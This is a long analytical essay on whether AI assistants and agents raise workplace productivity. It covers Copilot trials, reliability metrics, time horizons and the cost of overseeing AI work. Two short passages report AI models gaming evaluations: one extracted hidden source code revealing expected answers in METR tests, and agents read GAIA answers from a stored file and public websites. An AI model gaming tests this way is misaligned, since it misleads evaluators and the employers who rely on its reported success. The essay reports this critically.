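The evaluators found no robust evidence of a productivity gain, though they collected little data on productivity because it wasn't a main aim of the study. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement in those who had it. Some users said they had spent the time they saved on more strategic work. Others had gone to training sessions or taken a lunchtime walk, and while a walk may be good for civil servants, it doesn't make public services faster.

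Studies with comparison groups have found smaller savings. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 other staff in early 2025. After adjusting for job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. But the department had given out licences first come, first served, so users may have differed from other staff in ways the survey didn't capture. The tax authority, HMRC, allocated 3,000 licences at random, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. Users again reported their own savings, but HMRC corrected for uneven use and for who had responded, and estimated a saving of about 60 minutes a week, or 12 minutes a day. The trials covered different staff and jobs, so differences in method can't explain the whole fall from 26 minutes to 19 to 12, but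 a fall is what we would expect if keen volunteers had inflated the first figure.

Employers have kept buying Copilot licences. Nine of the twelve bodies in the cross-government trial renewed theirs, according to Microsoft's *AI Data Drop*. HMRC bought 32,000 in October 2025 and planned to have 50,000 in 2026 (Horton, 2025, *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*). In June 2026, NHS England announced Copilot for 505,000 staff (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*), after a trial with 30,000 people had reported savings of 43 minutes a day. If the true saving were HMRC's 12 minutes, the 31-minute difference across 505,000 staff would equal the full working day of about 35,000 people.

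Saving even 12 minutes a day could justify the price of a licence. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) calculated that a mid-level official would cover the cost by moving about 13 minutes a week, roughly 0.6% of working time, from low-value to high-value work. A licence can therefore pay for itself through a gain too small to notice in the organisation's accounts. However, the calculation leaves out training time and assumes that the official does use those minutes for higher-value work.

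### What software logs and payroll records show

The best trial of an office assistant used software logs to measure how workers spent their time, rather than asking them how much they saved. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm recruited workers and gave Copilot to a random half of them for six months. Microsoft's software recorded how long everyone spent on email, in meetings and in Word. Microsoft ran the experiment and employs three of the four authors, but the results are not especially favorable to Copilot.

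Workers with a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours on email each week, out of nearly 12. That is about 16 minutes a day, averaged over everyone who got a licence, including the 10% who never opened Copilot. The estimated saving is 3.6 hours a week for people who used it in at least half of the weeks. This is probably too high, because the method assumes that occasional users saved nothing, so any time they did save is counted as savings by regular users. People replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they seem to have done the same email work in less time.

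Regular Copilot users gained almost four hours a week of uninterrupted time, in blocks of half an hour or more without email, yet they completed about as many documents as before, though they finished documents written with colleagues about 25% faster. They used Copilot most in Teams, which can transcribe and summarise meetings, but spent as much time in meetings as before. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper on 56 firms, found that meeting time fell significantly in as many firms as it rose.

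Dillon and colleagues think that workers changed what they could change alone. A worker can clear an inbox faster alone, but shortening a meeting requires the cooperation of the other people in it. The typical worker with Copilot had only one close colleague who also had it. The effects weren't clearly larger in teams with more licences, but even in those teams only 37% of colleagues had Copilot on average, so the trial couldn't show what happens when a whole team has it. The logs also don't measure the value of the work, so a worker who used the four hours to win a new client would look much the same as one who spent them reading the news.

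Larger effects might also show up in pay and hours. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to monthly official records up to December 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots might be expected to change, such as marketing, IT support and teaching. The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in pay and hours among people and workplaces that adopted AI with changes among those that didn't. Most employers in these occupations had chatbot initiatives and workers reported benefits, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, for workers or for workplaces.

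The first version of the study, in 2025, ruled out average effects larger than 1%, according to FlowingData (2025). The revised abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* puts the limit at 2% after two years and reports that the result holds for heavy users, for workplaces that invested a lot, and even for workers who report large gains. The 26 minutes in the UK survey is about 6% of a working day. The study would have detected a saving that large among Danish workers if all of it had gone into shorter hours, but probably not if only a quarter had.

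But earnings and hours don't measure output. Someone who saves half an hour and fills it with more work has the same recorded hours as before, and may wait years for a raise. The Danish employers could therefore have gained quite a lot without these records showing it. The study is evidence against the idea that, by the end of 2024, chatbots had let employers cut many paid hours or had noticeably raised their users' pay.

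To detect an organisational gain directly, an employer would have to give the assistant to whole offices, chosen at random, and compare the work they finish: cases closed, errors, waiting times and costs. Such a trial has to be large. With a true gain of $\delta$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between offices, the number of offices needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the gain, is roughly

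$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If output varies between offices by 10% and the assistant raises it by 2%, a trial would need 400 offices with the assistant and 400 without to detect the gain. Good records of each office's earlier output might cut this to about 100 in each group. A bank with hundreds of branches could run this trial, and NHS England might come close by issuing its licences one hospital trust at a time, in random order. Most companies are too small. They could still measure minutes saved, but they would have to judge the organisational gain from less conclusive evidence.

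The age of the tools limits all these results. The Danish data end in 2024, and the Copilot trials with published dates ran between September 2023 and March 2025, when Copilot used OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. Today's assistants are much more capable and presumably save more time on more tasks. But whether the time saved increases output depends on the rest of the organisation. For example, a faster assistant doesn't shorten the wait for a supervisor to countersign a refund.

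### Faster ideas, slower tests

*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, more than three times the saving civil servants reported in the UK cross-government survey. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

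A laboratory that generates ten hypotheses a month and can test eight adds two to its backlog each month. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses, the backlog grows by 12 a month, and the laboratory still tests eight. Its scientists have saved time and produced more hypotheses, but the laboratory makes discoveries no faster because testing is the bottleneck. Codreanu and colleagues draw the same conclusion about science generally, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that experimental validation remains slow and expensive.

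Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* reports that the microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published, Penadés put the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the first was the team's own hypothesis. Penadés could recognise the right answer only because the team had already done the work. Another laboratory would have needed many experiments to test the five explanations.

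A longer backlog can lead to more discoveries from the same number of experiments if scientists, or an AI system, can identify the best ideas. A laboratory with 20 ideas, for example, could test the best eight. The survey can't show how often this happens, because it measured the size of the backlog and not the quality of the results. The seven hours are also the scientists' own estimate, with the same weaknesses as the civil servants' 26 minutes. But the scientists had little reason to invent a growing backlog, so the bottleneck probably did move for many of them.

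### What low use means

Low use looks like an even clearer sign of failure than saved minutes that don't help the employer. The Australian Treasury's trial of Copilot seems to be an example. The Treasury gave Copilot to 218 staff for 14 weeks, from May to August 2024, and most reported using it two or three times a week or less. Before the trial, 75% expected it to help with some of their work and only 6% expected it to be of little or no use. Afterwards, TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn’t treasured by Australian government* reported, 59% said it had been of little or no use.

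But these staff objected to Copilot rather than to AI in general. They told the Australian Treasury that Copilot performed worse than generative AI products they had used elsewhere, partly because the department's security settings restricted it. Someone who uses a better chatbot instead, with or without the employer's permission, appears in Copilot's usage figures as a person who doesn't use AI.

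Some people have few suitable tasks. In the Department for Business and Trade, legal and policy staff told interviewers that Copilot helped with simple jobs but was less suitable for work where every word matters. Differences in tasks probably explain only a limited share of the variation in use, however. Among Dillon and colleagues' firms, all of which had volunteered to be early adopters, average use ranged from 6% to 75% of weeks. The firm a person worked for accounted for about 26% of the differences in use between individuals, compared with 12% for their earlier habits in email, meetings and Word, and less than 5% for their industry. Training and managers' attitudes are plausible reasons for the gap between firms, but the researchers couldn't observe them.

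Staff who avoided Copilot in some programs may also have judged it correctly. In the cross-government trial, the share of licence holders who used Copilot in any month never went above 24% in PowerPoint or 23% in Excel, compared with a peak of 71% in Teams. The Government Digital Service took the low figure for PowerPoint as a sign that training could bring further savings. But Excel and PowerPoint were the two programs in which Copilot users did worse work in the Department for Business and Trade's small test. Some of the low use may reflect how rarely people open these programs. If the test was right, though, staff who avoided Copilot in them were avoiding worse work, and training them to use it more would have done harm.

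In other cases people gave up for poor reasons, or never properly started. A 2024 Australian trial issued nearly 5,765 licences across 56 government agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency, which coordinated the trial, relied on participants' own estimates of the benefit. iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* describes staff who forgot about Copilot because it was barely visible in the software, and others who had one bad experience or found that checking the output took longer than writing it themselves. According to Collab365 Spaces, 46% of non-users at HMRC cited worries about security and privacy. These people may never have learned whether the tool was any good.

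High use would be weak evidence of success as well, since the workers in the Microsoft study used Copilot most in meetings but spent no less time in them. Low use can still cover the cost of a licence. The Australian Treasury calculated that using Copilot twice a week and saving seven minutes each time would be enough. To find out why use is low, an employer can have some staff do the same tasks with the tool and others without it, as the Department for Business and Trade did, but with many more people. The employer can then check whether staff avoid the tool mainly where it performs badly. If they do, the employer needs a better tool or fewer licences. If they avoid it where it performs well, training and clearer rules on data are worth trying first.

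## Reliability as distinct from capability

One bad answer may lead a worker to abandon an assistant that usually gets the task right, just as one good demonstration may lead a manager to approve an agent that often gets it wrong. An average score doesn't help either of them much, because it doesn't show whether the same tasks fail every time.

To find out, evaluators run an agent on the same task repeatedly. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ do. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

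$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

For a single attempt, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate. With more attempts, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero. Evaluators usually estimate them from a fixed number of runs. If an agent succeeds in five runs out of six, any four of those runs include a success, so its estimated pass@4 is 100%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four runs leave out the failed one, so its estimated pass^4 is 33%.

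Suppose two refund agents each decide 80% of requests correctly. One fails at random, while the other always fails on the same fifth of requests.

| | Erratic agent | Consistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Right at least once in five runs (pass@5) | 99.97% | 80% |
| Right in all five runs (pass^5) | 33% | 80% |
| Right by majority vote of five runs | 94% | 80% |

The consistent agent is easier to delegate to because, as with the agent that failed only on orders sent in several parcels, the shop can learn which kinds of request to keep for its clerks. It can do this by running each kind through the agent once or twice. But the shop has to recognise the failing fifth of requests before the agent acts. If those requests have nothing visible in common, consistency doesn't help much, because most customers' requests arrive only once.

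Repetition can fix random failures, but the consistent agent would give the same wrong answer every time. A programmer with a good set of tests can let an agent retry until the code passes, so pass@5 is the figure that matters. Without such a check, the shop could run the erratic agent five times on each request and follow the majority, which would raise its accuracy to 94% at five times the running cost.

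### Errors over many steps

An agent's job can contain many steps, and an error in any of them may spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability $s$, and the agent never repairs an error, it completes a job of $n$ steps with probability $s^n$. Over 20 steps, 95% success per step gives 36% for the whole job, 99% gives 82%, and 99.9% gives 98%. To complete 99% of such jobs, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

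This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose one customer in twenty writes in a language the agent reads badly, and the agent gets every step wrong for those customers and none for the others. Its success rate per step is still 95%, but it completes 95% of jobs instead of 36%.

Agents can also recover from mistakes. An agent that looks up the wrong order may notice that the name doesn't match and look again. If it corrects four in five of its mistakes, 95% success per step effectively becomes 99%, and the share of completed jobs rises from 36% to 82%. But an agent can't take back an address it has sent to a stranger, so for irreversible steps, simply multiplying the original success rates gives a more accurate estimate.

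### Task length and time horizons

A more direct approach is to test agents on whole tasks of different lengths. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at METR, timed skilled people on software tasks and then worked out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they called the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

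In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 had been about an hour. They estimated that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

A 50% success rate is far too low for most delegation, so a company needs to know how long a task can be at 80% or 99%. The simplest way to convert one horizon into another is the constant-hazard model, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal error in every minute of the task's length. If $t$ is the length of the task in human time and $h$ is the 50% horizon, then

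$$\Pr[\text{success}] = 2^{-t/h}.$$

An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. Solving the formula for task length gives $t_q = h\log_2(1/q)$ as the longest task that the agent completes with probability $q$. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 27-hour horizon could do tasks of almost nine hours with 80% success, but tasks of only about 23 minutes with 99% success.

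The measured 80% horizons are shorter than this. METR's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong). The published estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%.

OpenAI's own data provide a rougher test. The company's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Under the constant-hazard model, that would put their 50% horizon between 1.8 and 3.6 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the company's published data to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment.

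| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, constant hazard | 80% horizon, estimated from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |
| OpenAI's internal research tasks | 1.8 to 3.6 h | 35 to 70 min | about 16 min |

The formula is too optimistic in all three cases, by a factor of roughly two to four, probably because it treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had the same chance of success on every task of a given length, the formula would predict six successes out of six on at most 7% of these tasks. When some short tasks are hard for the model and some long ones are easy, the success rate starts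 falling at shorter task lengths than the formula predicts, then falls more slowly.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports another departure from the formula. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, difficulty for the AIs hardly rose as task length increased from two minutes to 30. This suggests that something other than length makes agents fail at short tasks. An agent that can't read the shop's parcel records, for example, will fail at a refund whether it takes two minutes or 30.

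If the ratios for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 also apply to the newest models, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would mean roughly two to five hours at 80%. Nobody has a good measurement at 99%. METR doesn't publish one because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, as those at 50% and 80% have. If so, dependable performance would improve as fast as capability but start from much shorter tasks.

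The 50% horizons are uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This is lower than February's figure, partly because of a correction that cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Even from 12 hours, the constant-hazard formula would predict almost four hours at 80%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis published under the pseudonym ErnestScribbler, found that errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but moved the doubling time by less than 10%, so the trend is better established than any model's horizon.

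Cheating can also distort the measurement. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model had exploited the test, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Such a run may pass a benchmark, but it would be useless to an employer who had delegated the task.

Naam draws a much stronger conclusion from the companies' internal data. Google's 80% time horizon was about nine minutes, and Naam calculates that projections based on METR's chart are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. But the internal figures depend on the tasks as well as the models. Staff ask for things that turn out to be impossible, or change their minds about what they wanted. If more than a fifth of requests were like that, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. A company that delegates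 its work hands over those requests too, so nine minutes may be a fair guide to what it can expect, even if it understates what the model can do.

### Princeton's twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran agents repeatedly under changed conditions instead of varying the length of tasks. Their February 2026 preprint covers 14 models released over 18 months. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has since extended the results to 15 agents, adding GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It doesn't cover the stronger models that came out in autumn 2026. The tests use τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and GAIA, a set of open-ended questions that often require browsing the web.

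The team split its four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics:

- Consistency has four: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same.
- Robustness has three: how much accuracy remains when a tool fails, when data arrive in another format, and when someone rewords the instruction.
- Predictability has three: calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between stated confidence and the actual result.
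- Safety has two: how often the agent keeps to the rules, and how severe the breaches are.

The corrected formula for outcome consistency is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeed on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. The preprint's formula wrongly gave 0 to every task on which some runs succeeded and others failed. The researchers also found that agents could access GAIA's answers in a stored file and on public websites. They blocked that access, and their main conclusion remained the same after both corrections.

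Accuracy across the 15 agents ranges from 17% to 80%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent scores 0.77 for consistency, and an agent with 28% accuracy scores 0.76. Of the newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA but slightly more reliable on τ-bench.

Whether the overall gain is small depends partly on how it is measured. The weakest agent already scored 0.92 for robustness, so that part of the total had little room to rise. Unreliability, measured as the distance from a perfect score, fell by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. The separate metrics are more informative than the total, and the two that matter most for delegation changed differently.

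*Calibration* means that stated confidence matches the success rate. *Discrimination* means that the agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that gets 80% of refunds right and states 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence is useless for deciding which refunds a clerk should review. The Princeton team found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination had stagnated and in some cases worsened.

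The discrimination score is the chance that an agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed. Guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent scores 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the least accurate, and the highest score among the agents is 0.75.

Part of the improvement in calibration may come from higher accuracy. An agent that always claims to be 80% sure is badly calibrated if it succeeds 17% of the time, but it becomes perfectly calibrated if its success rate rises to 80%, even if it has learned nothing about its own limits. That would explain why the two metrics diverged.

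### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Newer models do much better on simple tasks, though they still have gaps. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered each question six times. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single tries. On the strictest measure, which requires four correct runs on each of the four variants, the same five models averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on that measure, 92%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, 19%.

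These figures don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong, and requiring 16 correct answers in a row is a demanding test that people wouldn't pass easily either. On the original question in each family, individual people were right 91% of the time, but all four people who tried it were right in only 63% of families.

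Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors are on questions it gets wrong every time. It answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four runs, and 97.5% correctly in all four. If its errors had fallen at random across all runs, it would have passed the strictest test on about 70% of families, but it passed on 92%. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got wrong only some of the time.

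So the best model resembles the consistent agent, but its failures are hard to anticipate. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a family, it usually failed just one variant and answered the other three correctly every time. A shop that tested the agent on a very similar request would have seen no problem. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, so a second model might well miss the first model's error.

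Models and people also find different tasks difficult. People did worst on logic, which models almost always got right, while models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Office checks designed to catch clerks' mistakes may therefore miss the mistakes that models make.

More computation helps with some of these tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its score on the strictest measure rose from 55% to 98% for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% for visual ones. A company that pilots a model at high effort and then deploys it at low effort to save money may lose much of the reliability it saw in the pilot.

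Models also differ in how often they signal doubt when they are wrong. Kelly and colleagues had an AI judge label the wrong answers. It classified 39% of Anthropic's failed cases as expressing doubt or offering alternatives, compared with 14% of Google's and 7% of OpenAI's. The researchers didn't label correct answers, so it is unclear whether doubt from these models is a useful warning.

A model that reliably flagged the questions it couldn't answer would be very useful to a company. Suppose two models each can't answer 300 out of 1,000 questions. If one guesses wrongly on 60% of those and the other on 5%, they give 180 and 15 wrong answers respectively. The remaining unanswered questions go back to a person, who at least knows that they need an answer.

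Two OpenAI models ranked highest for consistency in *Humanity's First Exam*, but OpenAI's models also hedged least when they were wrong. Buyers need to decide which kind of reliability the work requires before they can choose the most reliable model.

Mollick (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, based on early use of Claude Fable 5.2, that the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Fable 5.2 got 93% of single tries right on questions chosen because models had failed them. Simple errors may now be rare enough that one person seldom sees them, but a company that sends a model thousands of requests a day would still see them regularly.

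### Open-ended work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had scored 65% on average against a list of criteria. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither those two newer models nor the four others tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

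A model can score 65% without finishing 65% of the work. An article with clear prose and a wrong chart meets several criteria, but someone still has to fix the chart before publication. Criteria also compound like steps in a job. If a task has ten criteria and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independent of the others, it has only about a 35% chance of meeting all ten.

The gap between partial and complete success is even wider on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its 91 tasks come from simulated projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of scattered emails, messages and data files. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on individual criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Few employees would meet every item on a long list either,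 so the 3% probably exaggerates how far the model falls short of human work. Epoch AI's comparison with its own standard for staff is more useful, though 11 tasks at one organisation make a very small sample.

METR's latest tests show the same pattern. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

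The best models do much better than the others on simulated office work. The ORGWorld benchmark tests agents on nine-hour workdays in which their duties change and they must follow the organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 70% of these days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). A company that tried an agent built on one of those 13 models would have learned little about what Fable 5.2 could do.

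### Where the gap is closing

The gap between capability and reliability is closing quickly on short tasks with clear answers. *Humanity's First Exam* defines this gap as the difference between how often a model gets at least one of 16 runs right in a family and how often it gets all 16 right. The gap fell from 50 percentage points for Claude Fable 5.1 to 26 for Fable 5.2. It also fell from 17 points for GPT-6 Astra to 8 for GPT-6.2 Astra, although accuracy on single tries rose by only one point. Average scores near their ceiling can therefore hide large improvements in reliability, as well as large failures.

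This doesn't contradict the results of the Princeton team, which tested older models on tasks that required using tools over many steps. Even that team found moderate gains on structured work such as customer service, though hardly any on open-ended tasks. Nobody has published the same twelve metrics for the autumn models, so it is unclear whether discrimination has started to improve.

Within one company, reliability can vary widely between tasks that look equally technical, so an average success rate may not accurately describe any of them. Udinmwen reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

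A refund agent that uses messages and order records to apply a clear written policy does the kind of work where reliability has improved most. If the shop also asks the agent to judge from a customer's photograph whether a box was damaged in the post, the task depends on visual perception, where even the best models still make many of their mistakes. If the policy tells the agent to do whatever seems fair, the shop may have no agreed answer to measure its reliability against.

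## Oversight burden: the cost of checking AI work

An agent that makes mistakes can still be useful if a person catches them in time. But that person's time costs money, and checking is only part of the work. For the refund agent, the oversight burden has five parts:

- *Instructing*: writing out the refund policy in enough detail, and rewriting it when the agent misreads it.
- *Waiting*: the minutes a clerk loses while the agent works, when the gap is too short to start anything else.
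- *Checking*: opening the order and comparing it with the agent's decision.
- *Correcting*: redoing wrong decisions and writing to the customers.
- *Staying able to take over*: keeping enough clerks in practice to decide refunds by hand when the agent stops working.

Companies can easily forget to budget for staff to take over an agent's work, because the omission causes no problems until the agent fails. If the shop's agent went down, the day's requests would take 100 hours of work by clerks who might not have decided a refund in months.

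### The break-even condition

Delegation pays when the cost of running the agent, reviewing its work, repairing the errors that reviewers find and absorbing the errors they miss is lower than the cost of a person doing the task:

$$a + r + e\,d\,f + e\,(1-d)\,L < h$$

Here $a$ is the cost of running the agent on one task, including a share of the cost of instructing it, and $r$ is the cost of a review. The agent makes an error with probability $e$, and review catches a fraction $d$ of the errors. Repairing an error costs $f$, missing one costs $L$, and having a person do the task costs $h$.

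Suppose a clerk costs \$6 a request and the agent costs \$0.50. The agent gets 12% of requests wrong, and each error that nobody catches costs the shop \$60. A review costs \$5 and catches 90% of errors, and each repair costs \$6.

| Dollars per request | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Review | 0 | 5.00 |
| Repairs | 0 | 0.65 |
| Missed errors | 7.20 | 0.72 |
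| Total | 7.70 | 6.87 |

Both totals are higher than the clerk's \$6.00, although a full comparison would also count the clerk's own mistakes. Review removes 90% of the losses, but the shop pays \$5 for it on every request, including the 88% that the agent got right. Even a perfect agent would save only 50 cents a request if a clerk still reviewed everything. If the shop could identify the riskier requests, reviewing only those would cost less.

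### Why checking can cost as much as doing

The \$5 review costs nearly as much as the \$6 decision because the clerk has to repeat most of the work. Some work takes much less effort to check. If a developer asks an agent to rewrite a function that already has 200 good tests, running the tests takes seconds. If a mathematical proof is in a formal language, a computer can verify every step, and a person only has to make sure that the theorem is the right one. In both cases, somebody has already specified what counts as correct in a form that a machine can apply.

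Suppose an agent writes a ten-page legal memo on whether a shop may refuse refunds for opened software. A lawyer can confirm within minutes that the cited cases exist, but has to read them to know whether they support the argument. The memo may also have left out a case that points the other way. To find out, the lawyer has to do the search that the agent was supposed to save.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that open-ended text often has no single correct answer to check against. It cites studies in which people instead took fluent style or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. A language model can produce both even when the content is wrong.

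Tests also check only what their writers thought of. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590. One developer described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way people nearly always viewed their mail. The team noticed only after accepting the change. In the survey, 40% said they now saw subtly incorrect code more often than before AI, while 26% said less often.

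### METR's trials with experienced developers

The best-known trial of how much time this work takes used early 2025 models, which are now long out of date. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, and a virtual coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

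Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

Screen recordings showed that when developers had AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. Reviewing and cleaning up the output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. Together, these would take about 15 minutes of a 119-minute task, not counting the time spent writing prompts. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent much of this time on output they didn't use.

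Becker and colleagues think the setting contributed to the slowdown. The projects were large and old, with high standards, and the developers knew them so well that they needed little help. The researchers warn against generalising the result, which they say is consistent with large speedups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The developers' mistaken belief probably generalises better than the 19% slowdown. The civil servants who reported saving 26 minutes a day with Copilot were also estimating their own time savings, without random assignment to check the estimate.

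In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though a cut in pay from \$150 to \$50 an hour may have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, the true saving is 25%, but the study would measure no saving if the developer held back the tasks that AI speeds up.

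Timing the work had also become harder, because developers who ran several agents at once did other work while they waited and couldn't easily say how long any one task had taken. Working this way also wastes less of their time on waiting, but they then have to return to each agent's work and remember what it was for.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to account for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speedup of 20% using assumptions that its author deliberately set high. METR concludes that AI probably helped these developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. It has since also run surveys, but acknowledges that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately (METR, 2026).

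### Work that moves to colleagues

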